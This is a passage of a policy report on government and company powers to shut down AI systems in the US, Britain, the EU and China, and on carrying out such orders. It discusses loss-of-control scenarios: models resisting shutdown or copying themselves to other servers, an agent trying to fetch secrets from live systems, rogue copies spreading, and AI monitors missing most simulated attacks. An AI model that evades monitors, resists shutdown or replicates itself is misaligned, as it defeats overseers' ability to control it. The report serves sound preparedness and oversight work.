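The draft fits the Anthropic case even less well. In June, officials feared what people might do with Fable 5 after Amazon's researchers found a way around its safeguards. The bypass would probably fall under the same exclusion because the researchers were testing the model. There was also no public evidence that anyone had used it to cause harm on the bill's scale, so the secretary would have had to wait for an incident.

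This may be a good result, given how weak the public case for the June order was. But the bill does not change export-control law, so the Commerce Department could send another letter. Officials without evidence of a covered incident would have good reason to use the older power, which requires no such finding and has no 48-hour petition. If Congress wants its new procedure to protect companies, it has to make that procedure the only way to order a domestic shutdown.

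### A switch that the company controls

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed a simpler law, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a kill switch, but the company would decide when to use it, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). The bill therefore would not create a standby power. It would help if a company wanted to stop its model and had no working way to do so, but not if the company refused.

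On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single objection can block. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI instead. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause delay. He had called his bill imperfect but necessary, according to The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’*.

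A size and revenue threshold like Lieu's would address most of Paul's example by exempting the prescription software itself. It would not protect a doctor whose software runs on a large model that the government has shut down. The backup requirement is the best answer to that problem, but Lieu's draft only tells the department to consider it.

Paul's objection blocked only the fast procedure, and the Senate could still take up the bill in the ordinary way. But the objection shows how a reserve bill might fare in a real crisis, because Kennedy's bill was mild and left the decision with companies.

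### California's proposed order

Governor Newsom's recommendations come from a state report called *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the Government Operations Agency wrote with the Office of Emergency Services and outside experts. According to CalMatters, Newsom had two years earlier vetoed a bill that included a kill switch requirement. He changed his position after the summer's hackings and growing public alarm.

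The state could override a developer that cannot or will not contain its system only if officials had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, UA.News reports. This trigger applies earlier than the federal one because it covers dangers that have not yet caused an incident, but the state would have to prove more about the evidence and the company's response. The Office of Emergency Services would investigate after every order and update its guidance.

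The proposal also covers more of the technical work than Lieu's draft. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reports that companies would have to prepare containment plans with their cloud providers, including ways to stop training and disable autonomous agents. Independent testers would regularly check that a model cannot resist a shutdown or copy itself to other servers. According to the report, models already running on outside servers would be hard to disable, and a full shutdown would be the last resort.

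Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports another recommendation, to let the state cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. The cap could be useful, but it would apply before any emergency and affect ordinary research, so the legislature should debate it separately from the shutdown power.

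Congress might override part of this plan. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would create new incident-reporting duties and stop states from adding obligations on risk transparency and third-party audits, Broadband Breakfast notes. Those limits do not cover shutdown orders, so California might keep the power to stop a model but lose the audits and reports it would use to decide when to do so.

### Who decides, what stops, and when

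On 20 October, Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, warned that lawmakers had left it "dangerously unclear" who would order a shutdown, what would be shut off, and when that would be justified. The table shows how far the proposals answer these questions. It includes a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban artificial superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and temporarily pause advanced AI development.

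| | Who decides | What stops | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security secretary | Anything from one account to the whole system | After a covered incident; no end date |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company | The company's own model | Whenever the company chooses |
| California's recommendations | State officials | The least that removes the danger, possibly including training | On compelling evidence, if the developer fails to act; ends when the danger passes |
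| Sanders–Casar bill | Congress, in advance | Work on superintelligence and, for a time, advanced AI development | Without waiting for an emergency |

The Sanders–Casar bill is a standing ban, not a standby power, because it has no trigger and needs no activation. An effective ban could prevent some crises, but a ban alone does not establish how officials would stop a model that is already in use or that somebody has built illegally.

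California's proposals are the most complete, though its legislature would still have to enact them. The federal bill is clear about who would decide to shut down a system but vague about when they could do so, because its definition of loss of control could cover both trivial errors and the worst emergencies.

### The political dispute

Supporters say that companies should be able to stop what they build. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares the bill to the brakes that let cars go fast, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark told the BBC in June that the AI industry has a gas pedal but no brake. Lieu's office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown ability. The poll shows strong support for making companies build the switch, but it is much weaker evidence about whether voters trust the government to order its use.

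Thierer thinks officials are "very unlikely" to be able to use such a law in time, and more likely to use it wrongly. He also fears "a false baseline of safety", where companies meet the government's standard and stop competing to do better. His point about timing is persuasive, since the government would have learned about the Hugging Face attack after it ended. His argument about competition is weaker for an off switch than for safety testing, because customers rarely see how well a company's shutdown procedure works and so cannot reward a good one.

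President Trump opposes a slowdown in AI development, citing competition with China, and has called the demands for one a "conspiracy". This makes federal regulation unlikely, but he does not necessarily oppose emergency powers, since his administration took two models offline in June. It may prefer to use existing laws. If Congress passed Lieu's bill anyway, it would give the power to a president who had not asked for it, as it did with Nixon in 1970.

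None of these proposals has become law. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported on 29 September that it was unclear whether senators could introduce a joint bill before the election. On 26 November the AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants it passed before this Congress ends. He joins the House Democratic leadership in January, which should help if he has to reintroduce it.

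California could act first. Its legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he intends to work with them to turn the recommendations into law.

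## Emergency powers over AI in Britain, the European Union and China

British and Chinese officials already hold broad emergency powers that they could use against an AI system, though legislators wrote them with floods, epidemics and industrial accidents in mind. The European Commission has a newer power, written specifically for AI models, to require a company to withdraw a model from the European market.

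### Britain's general emergency law

The Civil Contingencies Act 2004 lets the British government make temporary regulations that can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can do. The monarch normally makes them on ministers' advice. If arranging that would cause serious delay, a senior minister can make them alone. Either way, three conditions must hold:

- an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur;
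- the regulations are necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect of it;
- the need for them is urgent.

Britain's Civil Contingencies Act 2004 defines an emergency as an event or situation that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or a war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to national security. The Act limits "human welfare" to a list that includes loss of life and disruption of money, energy, communications or health services. An AI-aided attack on hospitals or banks would easily qualify. If a model had copied itself onto rented computers but done nothing else, ministers would have to explain what serious damage it threatened.

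Under emergency regulations, ministers could order a data centre to disconnect a customer, or order a developer in Britain to stop inference. Courts can strike down the regulations, which must be proportionate and cannot amend the Human Rights Act. The regulations lapse seven days after ministers lay them before Parliament unless both Houses approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although ministers may then make new ones.

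These are strong safeguards for such a broad power. But the Act is weak in an AI crisis because it does little to prepare data centres for such an order. Officials could draft the regulations in an afternoon, but the operator might have no quick way to stop one customer's AI system without switching off everyone else's. The government has also been reluctant to use the Act, and relied on public health law and the Coronavirus Act during the pandemic.

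### The "last-resort" amendment

In 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed adding a power specifically for AI to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The bill updates Britain's security rules for essential services. It also extends them to data centres, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026). ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* says the campaign group worked with Sobel on the proposal. Eleven other MPs signed it, including two Conservatives.

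The text, in UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), would let regulations give a minister the power to shut down data centres, or AI systems that data centres run. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that:

- someone or something had compromised important computer systems;
- an AI system had caused or contributed to this, with or without a human directing it;
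- the result was a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

This trigger is better than the loss-of-control definition in Lieu's bill, because a chatbot that gives unauthorised refunds could never meet this one. It also allows action before the worst harm occurs. But the clause covers only AI systems available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to operators of essential services, so a model that escaped before release might fall outside it. The clause also would not help against a public model that was teaching someone to make a pathogen, since no computer system would have been compromised.

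The most useful part concerns preparation. Data centres used for AI would have to install any equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line to the minister, and run regular emergency exercises. Failing to do so would be a criminal offence. After a shutdown, an operator would have to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another before reopening.

The safeguards have gaps. Within seven days the minister would have to give Parliament a report and try to arrange a debate in each House, but neither House would have to approve the order, which would have no end date. The clause also gives the High Court wide powers to cancel or change a minister's requirements and to order compensation. As drafted, however, these powers apply when the minister enforces the rules directly, for example by closing premises because an operator has disobeyed or may be about to. An operator that obeyed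 the original order would apparently have to rely on ordinary judicial review. Parliament could fix this by extending the High Court's powers to the order itself.

The bill left the Commons on 16 June without the clause. In September the Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones tabled a similar amendment in the House of Lords, arguing that the government "currently lack clear statutory power to direct an emergency shutdown". His claim depends on the word "clear", because the 2004 Act probably does provide a power in the most serious cases. He also called the change a "vital safety net", according to ITPro's *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*.

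### Why the British government refused

The government rejected the idea on 11 September. Its spokesperson said that "Britain cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in Britain would not stop people from developing or misusing them elsewhere, according to LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026). The spokesperson added that companies are responsible for developing their products safely and that the bill would already improve the security of data centres.

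The point about foreign models is correct, and it is a serious limit on what Britain could do. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has said that much of the technology the country depends on comes from abroad. A British order could not stop a model running in Virginia, but it could stop copies on British servers, including any that were attacking British hospitals. The government's statement did not explain why that power would not be worth having.

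TechRadar's *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, an opinion piece by a software executive, makes a better objection. Large organisations run thousands of models and agents on shared infrastructure, so a shutdown aimed at one agent could halt everything else. The executive would rather companies knew which passwords and network connections each agent can use, so they can revoke only those. This is good advice for an ordinary incident, but it doesn't help when a company cannot find the agent or refuses to act, which are the cases a government power is for.

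The refusal did not come from a general reluctance to give ministers powers, since the same bill lets them issue directions to the organisations it regulates when national security is at risk. A minister might direct a data centre to disconnect a dangerous customer. It is unclear how far this power would extend to AI. UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes an amendment that Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron tabled partly to find out whether the bill's definition of a digital service covers generative AI models.

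Parliament might also not get a complete view of these directions. A minister told MPs that some part of Parliament would be able to scrutinise even redacted directions. According to an MP quoted in TheyWorkForYou's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), a later letter differed slightly, saying that the government would normally lay copies before Parliament, with an exception for national security.

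Narayan later promised stronger protections against AI threats. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of technology on society, objected that his pledges contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers", according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. On 19 October the government tabled a new AI clause for the bill. The clause is meant to help officials understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026) writes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that it gives the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. It is still unclear how much of that discretion ministers will use, because regulations and a consultation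 with industry are yet to come.

MPs debated the clause in late November. It covers incidents caused by a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When Chi Onwurah, a Labour MP, asked for an example, the minister said he might have to write to her. Miller notes in *Cyber security* that companies would report near misses voluntarily, if at all. His firm caught one of its agents trying to fetch secrets from its live systems, but because the attempt failed, it would not count as an incident.

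A week later, Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. That could settle who decides in a crisis, but the committee will have no shutdown power of its own.

### The European Commission's powers over models

The European Union's AI Act makes the Commission, the EU's executive, solely responsible for enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission's AI Office handles most of the enforcement. The rules began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. The table shows the steps it would normally follow.

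| Step | What the Commission may do | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Request information (Article 91) | Demand documents, test results and other information needed to check compliance | The Commission sets the deadline in each request |
| Evaluate the model (Article 92) | Test it through an online connection or by other means, including access to source code | No limit; the AI Office must first consult a board of national representatives |
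| Hear the company (Article 94) | Receive its objections to a planned measure | At least 10 working days, unless the matter is too urgent |
| Request measures (Article 93) | Have the company comply, reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | No fixed limit |
| Fine the company (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Only after sending preliminary findings and hearing the company |

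The Act uses the word "request", but a company that refuses can be fined. For a company with $70 billion of sales in the previous year, the maximum fine would be $2.1 billion, equal to 105 days of the largest daily fine in the AI Kill Switch Act. That is a much stronger deterrent, although the fine would come long after the emergency.

The Act gives the Commission some room to act quickly. The Commission must evaluate a model and find serious and substantiated grounds for concern before it can require a company to reduce a systemic risk. The clause on restricting or withdrawing a model does not mention an evaluation and requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". In an emergency, the Commission could therefore argue that it may skip the evaluation, and that urgency excuses it from hearing the company first. It would still have to hear the company as soon as possible afterwards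 and promptly review its decision. The company could ask the EU's courts to suspend the measure.

This would be a bold reading, and the company would reply that nobody can judge a withdrawal necessary without examining the model. The Act, as adopted in 2024, contains no separate power to impose interim measures on models. By contrast, the EU's Digital Services Act lets the Commission order interim measures against large online platforms based on a preliminary finding.

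When a company builds a product, such as a chatbot, on its own model, the AI Office also has the powers of a national market regulator over that product. If the office finds that the product endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it can give the company up to 15 working days to correct the problem. If the company fails to do so, the office can provisionally restrict the product or take it off the market. Acting against the product could therefore still take three weeks, unless the office sets a shorter deadline.

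Article 55 of the AI Act requires companies to test their most capable models and report serious incidents. The TechRadar piece treats this as proof that Europe chose continuous monitoring over a "red button", but Article 55 covers only the companies' duties, and the nearest thing to a button is the power in Article 93. That power would apply only within the EU's market, so a company could comply by blocking European users and keep running the model elsewhere. If a model escaped before release, there would be nothing on the market to withdraw.

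The EU's voluntary code for these models could help the Commission prepare to evaluate them in a crisis. Companies that sign it define tiers of risk based on what their models can do, and estimate when they will pass the highest tier any of their models has reached. The Commission could use these estimates to arrange access and testers months in advance.

### Two European crisis laws

Article 36 of the Digital Services Act applies when extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a large part of it. If a board of national regulators recommends it, the Commission can require very large online platforms and search engines to assess whether their services contribute to the threat and take measures against it. The company chooses the measures. The requirement lasts up to three months, and the Commission can extend it by three more.

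The crisis mechanism in the EU's Digital Services Act could be useful if people were spreading AI-generated instructions for making a weapon on a social network. It reaches an AI model only indirectly, unless the Commission has designated the service offering the model as a very large platform or search engine, a category that starts at 45 million monthly users in the EU. Even then, the Commission could not order the service to shut down.

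The Internal Market Emergency and Resilience Act of 2024, which has applied since May 2026, is even less suited to stopping a model. The EU adopted it after governments closed borders and competed for medical supplies during the pandemic. The Council, made up of ministers from the member states, can activate an emergency mode for up to six months at a time. The Commission can then ask companies to provide information and prioritize orders for crisis-relevant goods. If an AI-aided attack interrupted deliveries of spare parts for the power grid, the law might help restore them. It contains no power to stop software, and it excludes semiconductors, so officials could not use it to obtain chips as their American counterparts might under the Defense Production Act.

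### China's emergency system

China's Emergency Response Law covers four phases, from prevention to recovery. Local governments handle smaller emergencies, and the central government takes over the most serious ones. During the response phase, officials may restrict the use of equipment and facilities, close sites, and suspend business activities that could worsen the harm.

These powers would be broad enough to close a data centre. The main uncertainty is whether an AI incident fits one of the law's four categories: natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and threats to public order. A model that damaged the power grid would probably count as an accident, but one that copied itself without causing visible harm might not.

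China's rules on generative AI services, in force since August 2023, let regulators suspend a service if a violation is serious or the provider refuses to correct it. Under the Cybersecurity Law, officials can temporarily limit network communications in a particular area to deal with a major threat to public order, if the State Council approves. Officials could therefore cut off a model's users or its network. But the generative AI rules, like the European ones, mainly cover services offered to the public.

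China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" among the areas for monitoring and prevention, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, this indicates that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. President Xi Jinping's call in April 2025 for early warning and emergency response systems for AI supports that reading. But the listing does not show how officials would respond to a warning, and the plan does not by itself create a power to stop a model.

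The most practical document is a guide from TC260, the standards committee that applied the four phases to AI. The committee published a draft in December 2024 and the final version in September 2025. The guide sorts incidents into ten categories, including AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with a model, and grades them on four levels of severity. It recommends that companies automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs, act quickly on incidents, and assess their response afterwards. The guide is not binding, and China's AI rules so far deal mostly with harmful content and ordinary security failures.

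The paper on frontier safety policies proposes a way to extend this system to catastrophes. In a frontier safety policy, a developer commits in advance to test its models for dangerous abilities, sets thresholds for the results, and states what it will do if a model crosses one. The paper matches these commitments to the first two phases of the emergency law. Setting thresholds and planning safeguards would be prevention, and repeating the tests at set intervals would be monitoring. The paper recommends that Chinese regulators require evaluations for catastrophic risk and require frontier developers to maintain such policies.

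Some Chinese institutions are already working this way. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework with "yellow lines" for early warnings and "red lines" for unacceptable risks. A model crosses one of the red lines if it makes it easier to acquire and spread harmful biological agents. A government-affiliated institute has tested 15 code-writing models from Chinese developers and rated two as high risk. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability but has not published the results. A regulator could hardly rely on a threshold that only the developer can check.

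The proposal would apply during development, when a public-service rule cannot help, and deliberately does not cover the crisis itself. The paper compares its approach to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes, and in that comparison a shutdown order would be a fire escape. China would still need to decide which agency could enforce a red line against a developer that ignored its own policy.

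### Speed against safeguards

| | What officials may order | Who decides | Trigger | Fastest use | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 2004 Act | Almost anything proportionate | Monarch on ministers' advice, or one senior minister | An emergency that threatens serious damage | Hours | Both Houses must approve; 30-day limit; courts |
| Britain, Sobel's amendment (not adopted) | Shutdown of a data centre or its AI systems | One minister | Catastrophic risk from AI-related damage to computer systems | Hours | Report in seven days; courts; no end date |
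| EU AI Act, models | Withdrawal from the EU market | European Commission | "Necessary and appropriate" | Unclear if urgent; otherwise at least two weeks | Hearing; EU courts |
| EU Digital Services Act, crisis mechanism | Measures that the platform chooses | Commission, on a board's recommendation | Serious threat to public security or health | No fixed time | Three months, renewable once; EU courts |
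| China, Emergency Response Law | Closing sites, restricting equipment, halting business activities | Local or central government | An incident in one of four categories | Probably hours | Proportionality; officials must end measures once the danger is under control |

China's system looks the fastest, because officials at several levels can act and no legislature has to approve their measures. The law requires officials to choose the measures that do the least harm to people's rights. In practice a company has little protection if officials ignore this rule, since Chinese courts are not independent of the Communist Party. Developers would have a strong reason to cooperate, but also a reason not to tell officials about a problem that might lead them to close the business.

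The Commission, by contrast, risks acting too slowly. Its procedure protects companies well in ordinary compliance disputes, but 10 working days is a long time if a model is helping criminals attack hospitals. The urgency exception could solve this, although a cautious Commission might hesitate to use it for the first time in a crisis. It could reduce the uncertainty now by publishing the circumstances in which it would act without a hearing and by rehearsing one such decision with a company.

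Britain's 2004 Act combines speed and safeguards best. A minister can act within hours, and the regulations lapse unless Parliament votes to keep them. Sobel's amendment would have given Parliament less control, and its main advantage was its requirements for equipment and drills. Parliament could adopt only those requirements and rely on the 2004 Act for shutdown orders. This would give up the narrower, AI-specific trigger, but ministers would have to persuade both Houses within a week that the emergency was real.

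## Carrying out an order to stop an AI system

After officials sign a shutdown order, people at an AI company or a data centre still have to carry it out. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) finds that American proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to stop it.

### From the order to the restart

A developer's duty manager who receives an order to suspend a model has to check that it is genuine, because a forged order would be an easy way to take the company's customers offline. The company should call the agency back on a number it already holds. Gruetzemacher proposes that restarting a power system after an emergency shutdown should require two people to authenticate physically, and a company could similarly ask two of its officers to approve a shutdown. During these checks, staff can take steps that are easy to undo,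 such as slowing the model's responses.

The company then needs to work out what the order covers. Product names are a poor guide. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shared one underlying model, so an order naming only Fable 5 would have left the same model running as Mythos 5. Staff need a list of every place where the model runs, including test environments and versions that customers have adapted. This list is harder to keep than a list of training sites. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the possible sites are smaller, more numerous and less visible.

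To stop inference, the company refuses new requests and ends those in progress. This is simple for a chatbot, but an agent may be halfway through changing a hospital's appointments, so staff also need a record of unfinished work. Some tools allow narrower stops. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that can halt one request, one session, one agent or a whole company account.

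The MuleSoft product also blocks the agent's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it into other systems. A company should cancel these even after the model has stopped, because a surviving copy could still use them. If the normal shutdown fails, *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) recommends cancelling credentials, isolating the network or terminating the system through the infrastructure it runs on. That last step usually requires the cloud provider, which will want either an order addressed to it or a contract that lets it act at the developer's request.

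Stopping a system quickly can destroy evidence, because switching off a machine erases its working memory, which may hold the best record of what the system was doing. If the danger allows, staff should disconnect the machine from the network, copy its memory and logs, and only then switch it off. They should also tell customers which service is stopping and what to use instead, if possible before it stops.

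Someone other than the developer should then confirm that the model has stopped. A lack of monitoring alerts is weak evidence of this. Axios reports that when Anthropic tested its AI monitors on 40 simulated attacks over ten trials, the monitors missed 20 of the attacks every time and caught only eight of them in all ten trials. Spotting sabotage is harder than noticing that a model is running, but inspectors should still check independent records, such as the cloud provider's bills, network traffic and electricity use.

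Restarting a stopped system needs its own decision. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* proposes that when a model has outgrown its safeguards and caused losses, the company should audit everything the model did in that period, repair the harm, and keep the model off until its safeguards match the abilities it has shown. Gruetzemacher proposes restarting systems in a "safe mode" first for diagnosis.

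### Response plans for loss of control

These steps assume that somebody has already recognised an emergency. In the RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response, and no consistent approach to escalation in companies' safety frameworks. They recommend that developers prepare fast, flexible containment measures and rehearse alerting the right people. They also recommend that governments share information and track computing resources, which would also help governments find copies of an escaped model.

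*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025) sets out the three bands of severity that Apollo Research uses. Gruetzemacher builds on this work to match responses to incidents. He divides the response into containment, which stops the system from doing further damage, and threat neutralization, which removes the danger so that containment can end. Recovery comes afterwards, because if officials reconnected the networks while a copy of the system survived, they would have to contain it again.

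He also separates accidents from adversaries. In an accident, such as several AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow, he recommends circuit breakers, which cut the connection automatically and reset quickly, like a halt in stock trading. If a system is working against its operators, officials should escalate deliberately and keep each measure in place until they have verified that the threat is gone. His measures fall into three classes:

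- Class 0 disrupts no more than a single data centre.
- Class 1 restricts networks, computing or robots more widely.
- Class 2 shuts down critical infrastructure, including power.

Officials should use a class only when the incident threatens roughly as much damage as the measure itself would cause.

The scheme is sensible, but it leaves out detection, including how officials would tell an accident from an adversary's attack in the first hours. They could reasonably start with a circuit breaker, which costs little, and wait to reset it until they know which it is.

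Since the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI has adopted a procedure for pausing its agents. An AI monitor alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause its activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That claim is weaker evidence than catching a new attack would be, because OpenAI already knew what this one looked like. Still, a company that stops its own agents within half an hour will do so faster than a government could order it to.

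If the company can't or won't act, officials have to use blunter measures. The table adapts the escalation ladder from Colgan and colleagues' paper. The last step on the ladder is the least precise and most costly.

| Measure | Who acts | What may prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect and monitor | Developer, or the firm using the model | Nobody is watching closely enough |
| Disconnect and cancel credentials voluntarily | Developer, cloud provider | Nobody has a full list of the system's accounts |
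| Shut down the model | Developer | Copies run on machines the developer does not control |
| Shut down the facility | Data-centre operator | The operator refuses or nobody can reach it, and a court order takes time |
| Compel network disconnection | Internet carriers, exchanges, data-centre operator | Officials miss one connection, or their legal powers prove unsuitable |
| Cut grid power | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the system has computers abroad |

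Backup power is a practical obstacle to stopping an AI system. In two recent events, it kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

### What an order can achieve in four cases

An order works best against a model that runs only on its developer's machines, because one company can carry out every step and its staff know the system. Anthropic, which gets some of its computing power from Amazon, needed less than five hours to withdraw two models in June 2026, and a developer with no outside hosts could probably be faster. But the developer also operates the building, so if it refuses, officials would need a court order and people able to enforce it on site. They would also have to find out whether anyone had already taken a copy of the weights.

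When several cloud companies host a model, officials must reach all of them at about the same time. Otherwise customers, including any criminals, can move to one that is still running it. Each provider can stop the copies it hosts under its own name, but it may not know what its customers are running on rented machines.

Colgan and colleagues describe a harder case, in which a mid-sized firm licenses a frontier model, adapts it for commercial cyber operations and runs it in a shared data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals. Ordering the original developer to stop it would achieve nothing, because the licence gave the developer no control over the adapted agent or the hardware. Officials would have to go to the firm or the data centre. If neither acted voluntarily, Colgan and colleagues think officials would realistically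 have to go to court, and that no federal or state official could lawfully cut the power quickly. Section 215A of the Federal Power Act might offer a quicker route if the agent endangered the grid.

An order to the developer does much less once a system has copied itself to machines outside the developer's control. It can stop the original, cancel the credentials the developer knows about, and make the developer's engineers help identify copies. The remaining work depends on finding those copies faster than new ones appear. As an illustration, suppose that each copy produces *g* new copies a day, and that responders then stop a share *s* of the total. The number of copies falls only if

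$$(1+g)(1-s) < 1, \quad \text{that is, if} \quad s > \frac{g}{1+g}$$

If the copies double each day (*g* = 1), responders have to stop more than half of them daily. At 60% a day, eliminating 1,000 copies would take about a month, and at 80% about eight days. If the number grew tenfold each day, they would have to stop more than 90% daily. These estimates are optimistic, because the last few copies would probably be harder to find than the first. They show why a short, early order is more useful than a sweeping later one. Colgan and colleagues concede that a shutdown is unlikely to work on a system that moves faster than officials can detect it and issue orders.

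Officials might then consider global measures. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined three that the United States could in theory attempt alone and at short notice: disabling electronics over wide areas, shutting down the internet, and releasing specialised AI tools against the rogue system. His preliminary RAND study concluded that none was likely to be reliable or effective against a system that had already spread worldwide. Because acting alone at short notice would be risky and probably insufficient, governments need to plan and coordinate beforehand and, above all, prevent such a situation. Vermeer did not examine local measures such as cutting power to particular data centres, so his conclusion applies to systems that have already spread worldwide and does not make an early order pointless.

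An order can slow the spread of a model whose weights are public but cannot end it. Officials could make websites stop offering the files and cloud companies stop hosting the model. That would reduce casual use, since running a large model takes expensive hardware, but it would not affect someone who already has the files and enough computers. Somani and colleagues note that people can use and modify open models with little oversight, so officials may not know which versions exist. If someone used such a model in an attack, defenders would probably gain more from fixing the weaknesses it exploits than from tracking down copies.

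In the long run, specialised chips might help with models that have escaped or been publicly released. In 2024 CNAS proposed AI chips that run only with a valid authorisation, which officials could withdraw. Versions of the technology exist, but they would need better protection against tampering, and the countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to require the technology.

### Could attackers use the switch?

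The CyberScoop opinion piece *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes* argues that a mandatory shutdown ability is a deliberate weakness that attackers will try to exploit. The Clipper Chip was an encryption device that the National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in government access, and researchers found a serious flaw in it the next year. The piece acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because the chip exposed private messages while a kill switch threatens only the availability of a service.

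The comparison is weaker still because the bill would leave the company in control of shutting down its models. Anthropic could turn off its own models in June without such a law. The objection would apply much more strongly to a rule that gave the government direct remote control over companies' models.

However, a mechanism that can stop everything quickly is a better target for sabotage than a set of slow manual procedures. Gruetzemacher wants circuit breakers to "fail safe", so that a compromised breaker disconnects the system. This is right for containing a dangerous model, but it lets a saboteur cause an outage just by damaging the breaker. Separate controls for each region would limit the damage, and so would a rehearsed restart, because an attacker gains little from an outage that lasts ten minutes. A company could also reserve fail-safe disconnection for autonomous agents and let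 ordinary chat services continue.

The piece also predicts that foreign governments will avoid American AI agents that a company can be ordered to turn off. After June they already had this reason to avoid American agents, and a law with published limits might reassure them more than an unpublished letter.

### Hospitals, firms and defenders that depend on the model

Sudden shutdowns hurt people who did nothing wrong. ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'* quotes an executive at the security firm Illumio warning that workflows could break down overnight. Smaller companies are more exposed because they are more likely to depend on the same few models. Many firms are also unprepared to stop their own agents. In a survey of 459 security and compliance professionals by the software company Kiteworks, 79% had no tested way to shut down an active agent in real time.

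Slowing a service in stages gives users time to adjust, and works well when the danger comes from many people misusing a model. It works poorly against a system that is copying itself, because the delay gives the system more time to spread. Exemptions are also better suited to misuse, where officials can keep a model available to hospitals and cyber defenders, much as Lutnick let more than 100 institutions regain access to Mythos 5. If the model itself is out of control, officials have to contain the exempt copies as well.

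Fallback systems are more broadly useful. ITPro's experts advise firms to list which processes depend on which models and to arrange alternatives from another provider. A hospital should check that its alternative doesn't run on the same cloud, because an order against a data centre could take both offline. It also needs a way to work without AI for a few hours, since a competing service may be overloaded if the stopped system's customers all switch to it at once.

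Regular tests would show whether these arrangements work. ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'* proposes shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months, with penalties for companies that do not comply. This would interrupt service for only ten minutes a year, about 0.002% of the time. It would be better to stagger most tests by company, so that customers could test switching to a competitor. Five minutes is also too short to show whether a hospital could manage for a day without AI. Companies should occasionally rehearse verifying an order without warning, because a scheduled test won't show whether the duty manager can do it at two in the morning.

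## Standing channels and playbooks between government and AI companies

A standing channel is an arrangement, agreed before any incident, for getting information to people who can judge it and act on it. A duty manager who wants to verify a shutdown order by calling the agency back must already have its number. In June 2026, Amazon's warning about Claude Fable 5 went to the Treasury secretary, whose department neither tests AI models nor runs export controls.

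### What to agree before the first call

Each side needs named contacts with deputies and a phone number that someone answers at night. The company's contact should be able to describe an incident without waiting for legal review, and the government's contact should know enough about AI to ask sensible questions.

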